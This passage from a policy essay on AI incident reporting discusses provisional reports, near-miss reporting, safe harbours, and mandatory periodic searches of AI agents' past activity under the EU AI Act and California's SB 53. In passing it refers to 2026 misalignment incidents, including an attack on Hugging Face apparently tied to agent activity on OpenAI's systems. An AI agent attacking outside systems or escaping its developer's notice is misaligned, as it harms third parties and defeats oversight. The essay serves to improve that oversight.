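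Authorities can also accept early reports that are incomplete. The AI Act allows a provider to send a first report and complete it later, and SB 53 allows amendments. This gives companies one less reason to wait, but it shortens only the reporting lag. Early reports will contain mistakes. A report from OpenAI on 19 July, for example, would have described strange activity on its own systems and might not have mentioned Hugging Face. Authorities therefore need to label early reports as provisional and avoid penalising honest errors in them.

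California should also revise its totals for earlier years in each annual report, so that readers can see how many incidents came to light late. But revisions can make the most careful companies look the worst, because developers that search their archives will find more old incidents to report than those that don't. The state could reduce this unfairness by publishing how much of its agents' activity each developer had searched.

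### Wider duties to report

GovAI's brief recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover most of the 2026 incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not.

A broad definition of a reportable incident could bury an authority in trivial reports. OpenAI's internal monitor produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them from staff tests. A state office that received six or seven of these a day from each developer would have trouble spotting the serious ones. This is a good argument against reporting every near miss individually, but the attack on Hugging Face was clearly serious enough to report. Developers could report serious incidents and serious near misses immediately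 and send regular summaries of the rest.

SB 53 already sets a reporting schedule that could include such summaries. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, whether or not anyone has discovered an incident.

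On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended broader incident reporting, state safety standards and independent checks throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not law. The independent checks could do more to reduce late discovery than the broader reporting duty, if the outside experts can read agents' logs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also says that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

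OpenAI promised in September to publish its own framework for reporting misalignment incidents. A voluntary framework can take effect faster than a law and could include cases that no law covers. But OpenAI would decide the disputed points itself, namely what counts as an incident and when it became aware of one.

### The incentive not to look

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that outsiders would expose one in ten of the incidents it doesn't find, at the same cost to the developer. Each incident then costs the developer an average of $200,000 if it never looks, compared with $2 million if it finds and reports the incident.

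Searching would be cheaper only if exposure by an outsider cost more than $20 million. This figure leaves out the cost of the search, which makes searching even less attractive, and the benefit of stopping an attack early, which may be very large. A responsible company also has non-financial reasons to search, as Anthropic's two searches suggest.

Current fines do little to close the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But under all of these laws, a company that learns of an old incident from a journalist and reports it within the deadline would owe no fine for lateness.

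One solution is to give developers more reason to report honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours, which protect a company from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours before adopting them widely.

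A safe harbour could shield a negligent company from lawsuits by the people it harmed. Lawmakers could limit the protection to the contents of the report, so that a victim such as Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in. They could also deny protection to companies that report an incident only after an outsider has found it, which would reward companies that search for incidents themselves.

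The other solution is to require providers to look for incidents. The AI Act comes close for high-risk systems. Their providers must run a monitoring system that collects and reviews experience from the use of their products, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plans. But pre-release training runs and tests would mostly be exempt.

A broader rule could require developers to search past agent activity at fixed intervals and whenever another company discloses a new kind of incident. Developers would report what the search covered and what share of planted test cases it caught, even if it found no incidents. Without those details, a company could comply by running a search that was unlikely to find anything.

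Regular searches would be expensive, would expose private conversations to more reviewers and could burden small developers. Limiting the duty to the largest developers and starting with their own training and test runs would reduce all three problems. If developers searched every three months, they would find any kind of incident the search could detect within little more than three months of its occurrence. A 15-day reporting deadline would then limit the total delay between incident and report.
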